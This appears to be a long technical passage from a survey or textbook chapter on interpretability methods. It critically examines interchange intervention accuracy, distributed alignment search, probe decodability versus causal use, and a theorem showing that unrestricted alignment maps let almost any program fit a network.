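Strict training can produce test cases for interpretability methods. Compiled transformers can also be used as test cases, but their weights are so sparse that a method that works on them might fail on ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues used strict training to transfer the compiled programs into networks with more realistic weights.

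InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. For 85 of them, the program was written in RASP and compiled with Tracr. The other network runs a simplified version of a procedure that researchers found in the language model GPT-2 small for working out which person in a sentence received something. Each compiled head was assigned to a random head in the same layer of a network. These layers have up to four heads, so a method has to find out which ones matter.

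Gupta and colleagues studied 16 of the RASP networks in detail, all trained until they scored 100% on both kinds of swap on validation data. Swapping a part that the program doesn't use changed the output in at most 9% of cases, and for most of these parts it never changed the output. With ordinary interchange intervention training, swapping unused parts often had large effects.

When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some of the supposedly unused parts turned out to affect the output. In the worst network, zeroing a typical unused part changed the output 75% of the time. This is probably because a part can add the same constant on every input. Swapping replaces the constant with itself, so the output stays the same, but zeroing removes it. Gupta and colleagues accept that their networks may not entirely follow the intended programs, but note that many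 researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network into states that never normally occur.

When a network implements a known program, researchers can count a method's mistakes. Gupta and colleagues used such networks to test five methods that search for the parts of a network responsible for a task. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and checks the effect on the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons had found the two about equally good, but they relied largely on circuits worked out by hand. Such circuits are an unreliable standard because, in GPT-2 small, some parts outside the published circuit affect the output more than some parts inside it.

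But the new ranking may partly reflect how the test networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Small gradients would put subnetwork probing at a disadvantage it might not have in an ordinary network. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis because a method that fails on such small networks will not, they argue, work on large ones. The small gradients weaken this argument, because a method could fail on these networks for a reason that doesn't apply to others.

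Success on the benchmark is also limited evidence. Each network runs one short program, while a language model does many things at once and may use the same parts for several of them. The programs line up with whole heads and MLPs, so the benchmark cannot test methods that look for variables in directions within those components. Gupta and colleagues leave that to future work. The networks were also trained using swaps, so swapping should be expected to give clean results on them. Ordinary training does not confine a variable to one location, so a researcher who swaps values in an ordinary network may move only part of the variable, or several variables together.

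## Alignments to directions spread across many neurons

Swapping individual neurons can fail even when a network holds the value we are looking for. The earlier two-neuron example shows why. One neuron holds A = carry + bit and the other holds B = carry − bit. If we plot (A, B) as a point in a plane, changing the carry moves the point along the direction (1, 1), and changing the bit moves it along (1, −1). Later layers recover the two values and output their XOR.

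Suppose we want to copy the leftmost carry from the source 111 into the run on the base 010. In the base, the leftmost bit and its carry are both 0, so A and B are both 0. In the source, the bit and its carry are both 1, so A is 2 and B is 0. The program predicts that the first output bit will become 0 XOR 1, which is 1.

| Copied from the source | A | B | carry | bit | first output bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
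| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| the coordinate along (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Copying A transfers the source's bit along with its carry, and copying B changes nothing because B is 0 in both runs. No choice of neurons gives the predicted output. Copying only the coordinate along (1, 1) does, because it replaces the carry and keeps the base's coordinate along (1, −1), which determines the bit.

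### Learning the directions

In a trained network, nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns it from examples. It uses a matrix R whose columns are directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The first r columns, written Rᵣ, are the directions assigned to the program variable. A swap rotates the activations from both runs, copies the first r rotated coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates back. In one line:

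`h_new = h_base + Rᵣ Rᵣᵀ (h_source − h_base)`

In the example, r is 1 and the only column of Rᵣ is (1, 1)/√2. The source minus the base is (2, 0), which has a component of √2 along that column. The swap therefore adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2, or (1, 1), to the base.

R starts out random. For each training pair, the researcher runs the program with the variable set to its value from the source. Gradient descent then adjusts R to bring the network's output after the swap closer to the program's output. The network's weights stay fixed, unlike in interchange intervention training. After training, the researcher measures IIA on held-out pairs.

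The researcher still has to choose where in the network to look and how many directions to allow. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which also learns the number of directions.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a feed-forward network they had trained on the same task as the hand-built equality network. The task is to answer yes if the inputs are equal in both pairs or in neither, and the program has one variable for each pair. In the first hidden layer, DAS found directions for both variables with an IIA of up to 100% on the training pairs. An exhaustive search over groups of adjacent neurons reached only 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned directions reached 73%.

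Directions can score highly even when the network has not yet computed the variable. In a second experiment, BERT judged pairs of sentences that differed in one word, and DAS found directions with 100% IIA for whether one word implies the other, as "taxi" implies "car". But a further search split these directions almost perfectly into a part that held the first word and a part that held the second. The network was storing the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The directions for equality did not split this way.

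DAS can also score above chance on a network that has learned nothing. When Geiger and colleagues ran it on random, untrained networks, it did no better than chance on small ones, but its scores rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. An IIA from DAS is therefore weak evidence without a control.

### Binary increment in a trained transformer

Lu and colleagues used DAS to test whether a transformer trained to add 1 runs the carry program. The network has two layers, two heads per layer and about 404,000 weights. They trained it on half of the 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers. In all five runs, each with a different random seed, it added 1 correctly to every number in the other half.

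They searched for each of their program's three variables (the retrieved input bit, the carry and the output bit) at four points in the residual stream, namely after each attention step and after each MLP. Since each variable has two possible values, they allowed it a single direction. They ran a separate search for each answer position, with 2,000 pairs for learning the direction. The average IIA, in percent, was:

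| Point in the residual stream | Input bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first attention step | 98 | 53 | 52 |
| After the first MLP | 83 | 96 | 59 |
| After the second attention step | 72 | 69 | 64 |
| After the second MLP | 66 | 92 | 97 |

Lu and colleagues had predicted that the input bit would score highest after an attention step, because retrieving it means moving information between positions, and that the carry and the output bit would score highest after an MLP. All three predictions held. The best scores stayed at 95% or above for numbers of 8 to 24 bits, although the carry's fell from 98% to 95% as the numbers got longer.

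In the same network, swapping individual neurons gave an IIA of only 59–73%, so a direct mapping from variables to neurons fails. A coarser direct mapping, from each variable to a particular stage of the network, still holds. This difference makes sense because little in a transformer's design favours the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Little pushes training to store the carry in coordinate 57 rather than along a direction that involves all 128 coordinates. The order of the layers, however, limits what the network can compute at each stage.

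The comparison doesn't cover individual heads, because Lu and colleagues swapped directions in the residual stream, which contains the contributions of all earlier components. They did not swap each head's output separately, so we don't know whether one or both of the two first-layer heads retrieve the bit.

As a cross-check, they trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, without any information about the program. For each variable, the activity of one of the 1,024 entries correlated with the variable at 0.93 to 0.96. That entry's direction was also close to the one DAS found, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.91. This makes it unlikely that DAS picked arbitrary directions, though a correlation cannot show that the network uses them.

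### The rise of IIA during training

The network had memorised its training examples of adding 1 by about step 1,800, but it solved new ones reliably only from about step 18,600. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Lu and colleagues repeated the search on networks saved throughout training. While the network was only memorising, the lowest of the three scores stayed below about 56%. Between steps 12,500 and 18,600, all three rose above 95%. The score for the input bit rose first, with the rise centred on step 14,500, followed by the carry at 16,000 and the output bit at 17,200. By contrast, the overall size of the weights began to shrink around step 5,000 and did not change sharply when the network started to generalise.

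The timing supports the claim that the network generalises as it acquires the program's variables. It is less clear that the network assembled the program one variable at a time, as Lu and colleagues suggest. IIA compares final outputs, so a network cannot score well on the carry until it can also turn a changed carry into the right output bit. The input bit's score may have risen early simply because the network was copying its input. A network that only did this would get 87.5% of the bits right on average, because most bits do not change when we add 1, so swapping the input bit would usually have the predicted effect.

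### Controls that any correct network would pass

The main controls, the programs that end in AND or OR, do not add 1. The AND version turns 000 into 000, and the OR version turns 001 into 011. The network's ordinary outputs rule out both programs without any interventions. Ordinary outputs also rule out the increment program in a control where Lu and colleagues looked for it in a network trained to subtract 1.

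A more demanding control is a rival program that also gives correct outputs, such as the one that finds the rightmost 0 and writes 0s after it. Wu and colleagues compared such programs in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, and wrote four programs that all answer correctly. The first checks the price against each bound, and the second has a variable for only the lower bound. The third compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the interval, and the fourth stores the interval as a single value. Alpaca answered 85% of questions correctly. The first two programs reached an IIA at least that high, while the other two peaked at about 72%. Random rotations scored about 50% for the first pair and 60% for the second, so the programs that check bounds beat this baseline by a much larger margin.

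An alignment for the output bit is weak evidence for the carry program, because every program that adds 1 correctly contains this bit. The alignment also scores best after the second MLP, when only the final readout remains. Any network that gives correct answers must distinguish 0 from 1 at this point in a form the readout can use, so DAS should find a suitable direction however the network computed the answer.

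Tests at the last step of a compiled network can fail to distinguish the directions the compiler used from random ones. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) compiled two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". For each step, Lžičař deleted the pair of directions that the compiler had used and recorded how the outputs changed, then measured how well small changes along that pair and along 500 random pairs could account for the effect. At four intermediate steps, the compiler's pair accounted for it almost perfectly, and none of the random pairs did as well. At the step that computes the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's.

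### The evidence for the carry

The carry is therefore the most informative of the three variables. Lu and colleagues take its rise from 53% to 96% across the first MLP as confirmation that an MLP computes it, but attention must first gather information about the later bits.

If the network followed the B-RASP program's search for a 0, it would hold the carry immediately after attention, but the score there is close to chance. An average of the later bits stored along a single direction would also have scored well there, because swapping the average has the same effect as swapping the carry. So attention apparently produces information spread over several directions, which the first MLP turns into a carry. If the scores are right, they support the claim that the network computes a carry but are evidence against the simple search that B-RASP describes.

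Lu and colleagues also found that a one-layer network reached only 61% on its worst variable, and they conclude that the program requires two stages. The version with a search does not require two, because one head could retrieve the input bit while another searched for a 0, and a single MLP could then compute the XOR.

The carry is also very unevenly distributed. For 16-bit numbers, the leftmost carry is 1 only for 0111111111111111 and 1111111111111111. Sampled pairs always differ in the carry, so every training and held-out pair for this position includes one of those two numbers. A direction that only recognised them could pass. The rightmost carry is always 1, so no pair differs there and the position can't be scored, even though the reported average is over all 16 positions. The middle and later positions provide a fairer test.

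Two of the reported scores are hard to reconcile with the definition of IIA. One is the carry's 96% under the AND and OR controls, which should have been lower. If the network follows the XOR program, a swapped carry should match the AND program's prediction about a quarter of the time and the OR program's about three quarters of the time, though learning a new direction for each program might change these numbers. Lu and colleagues explain that only the rule for the output bit has changed, so the other variables are unaffected. That would be true if they scored the carry without using the altered rule, but then the control would not have tested the carry.

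The other is the carry's 92% after the second MLP. Only a linear readout follows, so the output depends on whether a weighted sum of the activations is above or below a threshold. A swap adds the source's contribution to this sum and subtracts the base's. When two inputs have different carries but both give an output bit of 0, the program predicts that swapping the carry in either direction will change the output to 1, so the sum would have to rise both times. But the two swaps change the sum by equal and opposite amounts, so at most one can succeed. Half of all pairs with different carries have equal outputs, so no swap along fixed directions could score above 75% here. A normalisation step before the readout might loosen this limit, but otherwise 92% is impossible.

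These discrepancies suggest that some of the scores for the carry do not measure its effect on the final output, although they are supposed to. The 96% after the first MLP could still be correct, because nonlinear steps follow it, so the 75% limit does not apply. But the experiment needs repeating, preferably with a rival that gives correct outputs, before it can count as strong evidence.

### Decoding a value and using it

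A linear probe also finds a direction in activation space, but that direction may not be a good substitute for one found by the search, even when the probe is accurate. In Lu and colleagues' network, linear probes decoded all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but swapping along the probes' directions gave an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of only 68–82%.

The best direction for reading a value may not be the direction in which the activations move when that value changes. Suppose one neuron holds carry + bit and a second holds the bit. A probe can read the carry perfectly by subtracting the second neuron from the first, which means reading along the direction (1, −1). But when the carry changes and the bit does not, only the first neuron changes, so the activations move along (1, 0).

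Suppose the base has a carry of 0 and a bit of 1, giving activations (1, 1), and the source has a carry of 1 and a bit of 0, giving activations (1, 0). Swapping along the probe's direction gives (1.5, 0.5). The carry is now 1, as intended, but the bit has moved to 0.5, halfway between its two possible values. No single direction would give a clean swap in this network, because the carry and the bit are not stored at right angles and DAS considers only rotations. If DAS's high scores in the increment network are right, they suggest that the network's variables are stored at nearly right angles.

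A probe can also succeed when the network does not use the value, because the probe is itself a small computation and may work out the value on its own. The earlier case of reading the carry from the position of the rightmost 0 is an example.

In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, where a third input, D, specifies which digit. The textbook method divides N by B^D, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by B. The networks were right 99.83% of the time, and probes could read each intermediate result of this method. At the D token, the probes recovered the quotient with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

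Darade and Thorat then tested what information the answer positions receive from that token. They replaced what these positions read from it through attention with what they would have read on another input. If this information included the quotient, a different N or B in the other input should have affected the answer, but it never did. When only D was different, the network switched to the other input's answer 99.84% of the time. The token passed on which digit to report, but not the quotient that the probe had found there.

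They also found that probes could read some of the intermediate results nearly as well before training as after. A randomly initialised network still mixes its inputs together, and a probe can apparently recover much of the information from these mixtures. This is a good reason to run probes on an untrained network too, although the comparison only shows what training added, not what the network uses.

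*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports the same gap in small transformers that predict closing brackets. Probes could read nesting depth and the distance between two brackets in the nesting structure, but removing the directions they found made little difference to the network's predictions. Preventing a closing position from attending to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for blocking a random position. The decisive step here was a selector, the part of a RASP program that Lu and colleagues' causal model leaves out.

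The network may still use depth and distance. Sharma and colleagues report further interventions on queries and keys that suggest these directions help determine where the second layer attends. A network may also hold a value in several places, so that removing one copy has no effect, and deleting something unrelated to the program can cause errors. For both reasons, removal is a poor test of whether a network uses a value.

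*Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP*, a 2026 workshop study, found that accuracy depended on the subspaces where probes had found a RASP-L program's values. The networks therefore use something in those subspaces, but it need not be the program's values. For example, a network might store the position of the rightmost 0 instead of a carry. Removing the directions from which a probe reads the carry would still ruin accuracy, because it would damage the stored position. To show that the network uses a carry, researchers would have to swap the subspace's contents between inputs and check that each output changes as the RASP-L program predicts. Transformers generalise beyond their training distribution on the tasks studied, so a successful test would connect the work on generalisation to mechanisms inside the networks.

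### Looking for a carry in language models

Language models can do ordinary addition, which also has a carry. *MIB* illustrates the test with two-digit sums. The base is 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which does not. If the chosen directions encode the carry, replacing their values in the base run with those from the source run should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

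In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked for the carry in Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, while it worked through longer sums in writing. Probes could decode the carry with similar accuracy before and after the model's final training stage, which used reinforcement learning. Dalton then tried to change the carry, using pairs of sums in which a different carry should alter only one digit of the answer.

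Steering the model along the probes' directions did not work. Boundless DAS produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 held-out pairs before the final training stage and 12.5% after it. Copying all the activations at one layer for the eight tokens before the relevant calculation never produced the predicted answer.

These scores are not directly comparable with those for binary increment, because Dalton required the whole answer to be right, while Lu and colleagues scored one bit at a time. Still, 12.5% is far too low to support the claim that the chosen directions hold the carry. Dalton points out that the model may not add by carrying at all, but that the score could also be low because the search looked in the wrong place or failed to find the best directions, or because the model spreads the carry over many tokens and layers.

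The carry might also be present in a form that no set of directions can isolate, in which case a more flexible map could succeed where a rotation fails. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that nonlinear methods improved scores on *MIB*'s tests for locating variables. However, a more flexible map also has more ways to fit a program that the network does not run.

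## What the criterion loses when any mapping is allowed

With no limit on the alignment map, almost any program for a task will fit a network that solves it. An alignment map is a function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates that can stand for program variables. Swaps work as in DAS, except that the map can be any invertible function, not only a rotation, and its inverse turns the swapped coordinates back into activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with such maps and under five assumptions, every program that solves the task passes every swap perfectly, including swaps of several variables at once.

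### A map that looks up the answer

Suppose a network adds 1 to three-bit numbers, and one of its layers has two neurons. As long as the eight possible inputs produce eight different pairs of activations in this layer, we can choose a map that sends the activations for each number n to the coordinates (n, n). The input 101 is binary for five, so the map sends its activations to (5, 5).

We assign the first coordinate to the leftmost carry. The definition allows this because the coordinate identifies the whole input, and the input determines the carry. We then swap the carry from 011 (three) into the run on 101 (five). The coordinates become (3, 5), which no input produces. The map's inverse has to turn this pair into some activations, and we can choose which ones.

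The carry program outputs 010 in this case, so we choose activations from which the rest of the network outputs 010. They are easy to find. The network outputs 010 when it adds 1 to 001, and a tiny change to the activations for 001 will not affect the answer. (We need the tiny change because the original activations already belong to the coordinates (1, 1), and an invertible map cannot use them twice.)

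There are 56 mixed pairs like (3, 5), and we can deal with each in the same way. The carry program then has an IIA of 100%. But so does the rival program that finds the rightmost 0, if we choose different activations for the mixed pairs:

| Base | Source | Coordinates after the swap | Output we choose for the carry program | Output we choose for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 011 | (3, 5) | 010 | 100 |
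| 011 | 101 | (5, 3) | 000 | 010 |
| 101 | 110 | (6, 5) | 110 | 101 |

The two alignments do not contradict each other, because they overwrite the network's activations with different values. But neither shows how the network adds 1, because the map identifies both inputs, computes what the program would output, and supplies activations that lead to that output. The network only has to keep different inputs distinguishable before this layer and turn activations into answers after it.

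Sutter and colleagues' proof extends this idea to infinitely many inputs and to programs with variables in several layers. At each layer, the map ensures that no two activation vectors that can occur share a value in any coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input and any swaps in earlier layers. This is possible because the activation vectors that can occur can be listed one by one, whereas there are too many real numbers to list. Swaps leave one spare coordinate unchanged, so it still identifies the base input. The inverse map sends each new combination of coordinates to unused activations that give the required output. There are always enough of these because any activation vector that gives a clear answer is surrounded by a region of vectors that give the same answer.

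Requiring the map to be continuous would not prevent this for a finite set of inputs. In two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible map can move any finite set of points to any other set of the same size.

### The five assumptions

In plain words, the theorem assumes that:

1. One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended.
2. Different inputs never produce identical activations at any layer.
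3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations from which the rest of the network would give it.
4. The network has enough layers to hold the program's variables in the order the program computes them, and enough neurons to leave one spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Text and digital images satisfy the first assumption. For the second, Sutter and colleagues proved that untrained transformers almost surely keep different inputs apart. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that this remains true after any finite number of training steps, under mild conditions. In billions of comparisons between prompts in six language models, they also found no two with the same activations. Both proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, so rounding could in principle give different inputs the same activations.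 For programs with variables in several layers, the theorem also needs activations produced by earlier swaps to stay distinct, which these comparisons did not test.

The third assumption can fail, because some language models may have words they can never output. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) also proves that the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-style transformers can produce any output vector, given a suitable input.

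The fourth assumption still rules out some programs. The school method for adding 1 to a 16-bit number needs a chain of 16 carries. Lu and colleagues' two-layer transformer has only four stages that can hold them, so the theorem does not apply to this version of the program.

The last assumption is necessary because a map cannot change a network's answers on runs without a swap, since applying the map and then its inverse leaves the activations as they were. But IIA counts only runs with a swap, so it can be high even when those answers are wrong.

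### High scores on networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps by gradient descent. Their nonlinear maps were reversible networks, whose design guarantees an exact inverse. They compared these with rotations and the identity map, which gives each variable its own neurons.

The main task was the equality task from the original DAS experiments, with two pairs of items to compare. Each item was a vector of four numbers, and the trained network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. One program computed both equalities before comparing them, and another computed only the first equality as a separate step.

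The identity map generally gave the lowest IIA. With rotations, IIA for both programs fell substantially in the third layer, but with a ten-layer reversible network as the map, it was nearly perfect in every layer. So whether a layer appeared to hold the variables depended on the map. We should expect this if the input can still be identified from every layer, because a powerful enough map can then compute the equalities from any of them.

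The nonlinear maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. These networks had not learned to compare anything, so the maps themselves must have computed much of the comparison.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to build a different program into each of two networks. The programs were (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R) and Q AND (P OR R), where P, Q and R each state that one of three pairs matches. They always give the same output but compute different intermediate values. With rotations, the built-in program scored about 100% in the layer where it had been placed, while the other program scored around 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost completely disappeared. This is good evidence that a restricted map can distinguish programs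 when a flexible one can't. But the experiment favoured rotations, because training had put the variables in separate groups of neurons, where no nonlinear map was needed to find them.

Sutter and colleagues got their most striking results from language models. In indirect object identification, a model reads text such as "Ana and Ben were in the kitchen. Ben gave the cup to" and should answer "Ana". The program has one variable, which records whether the names come in the same order in the second sentence as in the first. If they do, the answer is the second name, and otherwise it is the first. They tested four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and only the two larger ones learned the task.

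Nonlinear maps at the middle layer gave alignments with an IIA of 100% for untrained versions of all four models. The maps may have learned to do the task themselves. When one was trained on the smallest untrained model, its error stayed level for about 2,000 steps and then suddenly dropped, much as a network's error does when the network learns a task.

Simpler maps worked only later in training. The largest model began to get the task right around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

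### Maps that exist but cannot be learned

For one program, IIA in the hidden layers stayed at around 50% with all three kinds of map, including the nonlinear ones. The program copies the first of the four vectors in the equality task and computes everything else in a single step. Any network that solves the task does implement this program, though, if the input itself can count as the copy.

The theorem implies that a perfect map should exist, if we ignore that real-valued inputs violate the first assumption. To find out what had gone wrong, Sutter and colleagues measured the score on the training examples themselves. With 1,000 examples the map reached over 99%, but with 1.28 million it did not get above 55%. It apparently had enough capacity to memorise the smaller set but not the larger one.

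The activations probably still contained the exact value of the first vector, because no two of 1.28 million random inputs gave identical activations. But this information was hard to use, because the network had squeezed together inputs that it could treat alike, leaving only tiny differences between their activations. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same two equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest for inputs with different answers were about 0.09 apart, some 270 times further. For the raw inputs, this ratio was only about 2.

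A map can also fit its training examples and fail on new ones. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with different names for training and testing. They could no longer find an alignment when the model was untrained, but on the trained model nonlinear maps still scored perfectly and rotations still scored fairly high.

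We would expect this pattern if the trained model compares the names itself. The map then only needs to find the result, which looks the same whoever the sentence is about. In the untrained model, the map has to recognise and compare the names itself, and it learned to do so only for names in its training data.

But the equality task shows that success on new inputs is not enough. Its test vectors consisted of fresh random numbers, and the maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks, apparently because they had learned a fairly general way to compare vectors. A test on new inputs detects memorisation, but it can miss a map that has learned to do the task itself.

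### Putnam's rock

Philosophers raised a similar problem long before. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. John Searle argued for a similar conclusion in 1990. If they were right, even a rock would run every such program, and saying that a brain runs one would be uninformative.

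Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument using an automaton that alternates between states A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can treat each of the seven minutes as a different state. If we label the first, third, fifth and seventh "A" and the others "B", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

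Chalmers objects that this covers only what happened to the rock in those seven minutes. To implement the automaton, the rock would also have to move to the right state if its surroundings had been slightly different, or if it had started in another state. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with the weaker claim that over a finite period every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the states the automaton actually passes through. A trace is not enough for networks, because the two ways of computing carries described earlier, from the input bits or from the next carry, leave the same trace on every input and differ only under intervention.

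Chalmers also found that asking what would have happened does not by itself solve the problem. Suppose a system gives the right outputs and has an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. It also has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, which supplies any states the inputs would never reach. Such a system implements every automaton with the same outputs. For example, one automaton always outputs 0, and another tests whether a number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. A machine built to run the first would also implement the second if we attached an input memory and a dial.

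This is close to Sutter and colleagues' theorem. In both cases the system keeps a record of its inputs, and the mapping uses the record to look up whatever state the program should be in. A transformer already has such a record without an added input memory, since Nikolaou and colleagues can reconstruct a prompt exactly from a model's activations.

Chalmers's solution was to require more structure, using combinatorial state automata. Each state of such an automaton is a list of components, and each component's next value depends on the current components and the input. A physical system implements the automaton only if separate parts correspond to the components and interact as its rules specify for every combination of values. Very few systems will meet this condition for a complex automaton.

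The theorem meets most of this requirement, because its program variables also have separate coordinates that one can set independently. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument and think it probably also applies to earlier causal accounts of implementation. However, Chalmers also requires each component to occupy its own physical region. For a neural network, this would mean giving each variable its own neurons, as the identity map does. That seems to block the theorem, because we could no longer choose where to map a mixed pair of coordinates. Requiring separate neurons would also exclude networks that store a carry along a direction across many neurons.

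### Implementing a program and explaining behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion, because their minimal notion of implementation requires only that we can control the network in the program's terms. They suggest that we could even read the proof as a recipe for building the necessary interventions.

This control is less useful than it sounds. In the three-bit example, we can make the network output 010 whenever the carry program does, but only because the map computes that output and finds activations that produce it. We could control the network just as well by copying in activations from its run on 001, without mentioning a carry. The same method works for the rival program, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

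Geiger, Harding and Icard expect a good explanation to help with prediction as well as control. They think it would be hard to ask for more than control if we only wanted to describe a fixed set of behaviours in one unchanging system. But we usually see a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the system will do on other inputs, or after more training.

One example is a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, once they can tell up from down. That prediction depends on whether the child uses the same procedure for new objects. A mapping fitted only to shapes and faces may not predict how the child will do with arrows, and if it has little to do with how the child normally compares things, we are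 unlikely to learn from it whether the procedure carries over.

There is some evidence that locating variables can help with such predictions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Huang and colleagues, who studied how models handle variants of a task, such as checking whether a price lies in a range when the currency changes. Variables located with linear maps helped predict whether the models would succeed, in cases where other prediction methods could fail.

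Separating implementation from explanation seems reasonable, but people who ask whether a transformer runs the carry program usually want to know what it will do with other numbers. An answer that allows any map is of little use to them, so they still need to decide which maps to allow. Geiger, Harding and Icard say the right restrictions may differ between kinds of system and kinds of task.

They also describe the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments as strikingly difficult to find, which is true for the program that copies the first vector. But ordinary gradient descent found nearly perfect maps for several other programs, so we cannot rely on bad maps being hard to learn.

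### Restricting the map

The easiest safeguard is to repeat the whole search on an untrained network. This assumes that an untrained network does not run the program, so any success on it comes from the map. If the search finds a map that scores 100% on random weights, a score of 100% on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the program.

Subtracting the untrained score does not solve this. The two smaller Pythia models scored lower after training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the models' activations came to point in similar directions, which made it harder for the map to extract information. So the difference in scores partly reflects how easy the activations are to read, and it could be negative even for a network that runs the program. The control works best with a map that is too weak to succeed on random weights.

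Tests on held-out inputs are useful only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that matters. The maps for the untrained Pythia models passed when sentences were split at random but failed on new names. For adding 1, holding out all numbers with long carries would be better than holding out numbers at random, because a map that had memorised short carries would then fail. But a map that had learned to compute carries itself would still pass.

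We could also limit the map's complexity. Powerful probes raise the same problem, and researchers who study them have debated it for years. They have proposed testing how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity, and measuring how many bits it takes to describe the probe together with its errors. Sutter and colleagues point out that this debate never settled on one solution.

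Any such limit assumes that the network stores its variables in a form that is simple by the chosen measure. Sun and Toneva, for instance, allow only linear maps that never make a vector longer. This would prevent a map from magnifying tiny differences like those that preserved the first vector in the equality task. But dividing a layer's activations by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten might make an acceptable map unacceptable, even though the network would still compute the same thing.

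There is also no obvious cutoff for how complex a map can be. The ten-layer map in the equality task was complex enough to fit random networks but too simple to copy the first vector. Reporting the simplest map that works is probably more informative. For the largest Pythia model, the complexity of that map changed in a sensible direction during training, while the eight-layer map's score hardly changed.

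Most researchers restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions, which prevents the trick in the proof. A rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 adjustable angles, far too few to store separate answers for 1.28 million swaps. The number of angles grows with the width of the layer, which may be why DAS scored above chance on very wide untrained networks.

Using linear maps assumes that networks store variables along directions, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. This is plausible because attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying their inputs by matrices, so later layers can easily read a value stored along a direction. The Pythia results also fit the hypothesis, since rotations succeeded at roughly the same stage of training as the model did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Rotations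 also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task.

The assumption that each variable lies along a direction can be wrong. Suppose a network stores the carry and the input bit together in one neuron as 2 × carry + bit, and outputs 1 when this number is 1 or 2. The output bit is always right, and we can recover the carry exactly from the number. Suppose the base has a carry of 0 and a bit of 1, so the neuron holds 1, and the source has a carry of 1 and a bit of 0, so it holds 2. Swapping only the carry into the base should change the neuron to 3 and the output to 0, but a swap along any direction leaves the neuron between 1 and 2 and the output at 1. A nonlinear map that separates the carry from the bit would correctly pass in this case.

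Real networks sometimes do something similar. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. They know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly. But most searches have used linear maps, which would tend to miss such cases. The carry that Dalton failed to find in Olmo could be one of them.

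Finding a linear map that works is stronger evidence than finding an unrestricted one, because a linear map can do less of the computation itself. It can still be misleading. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even rotations can fit spurious features.

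## Linear alignments that pass the test for the wrong reason

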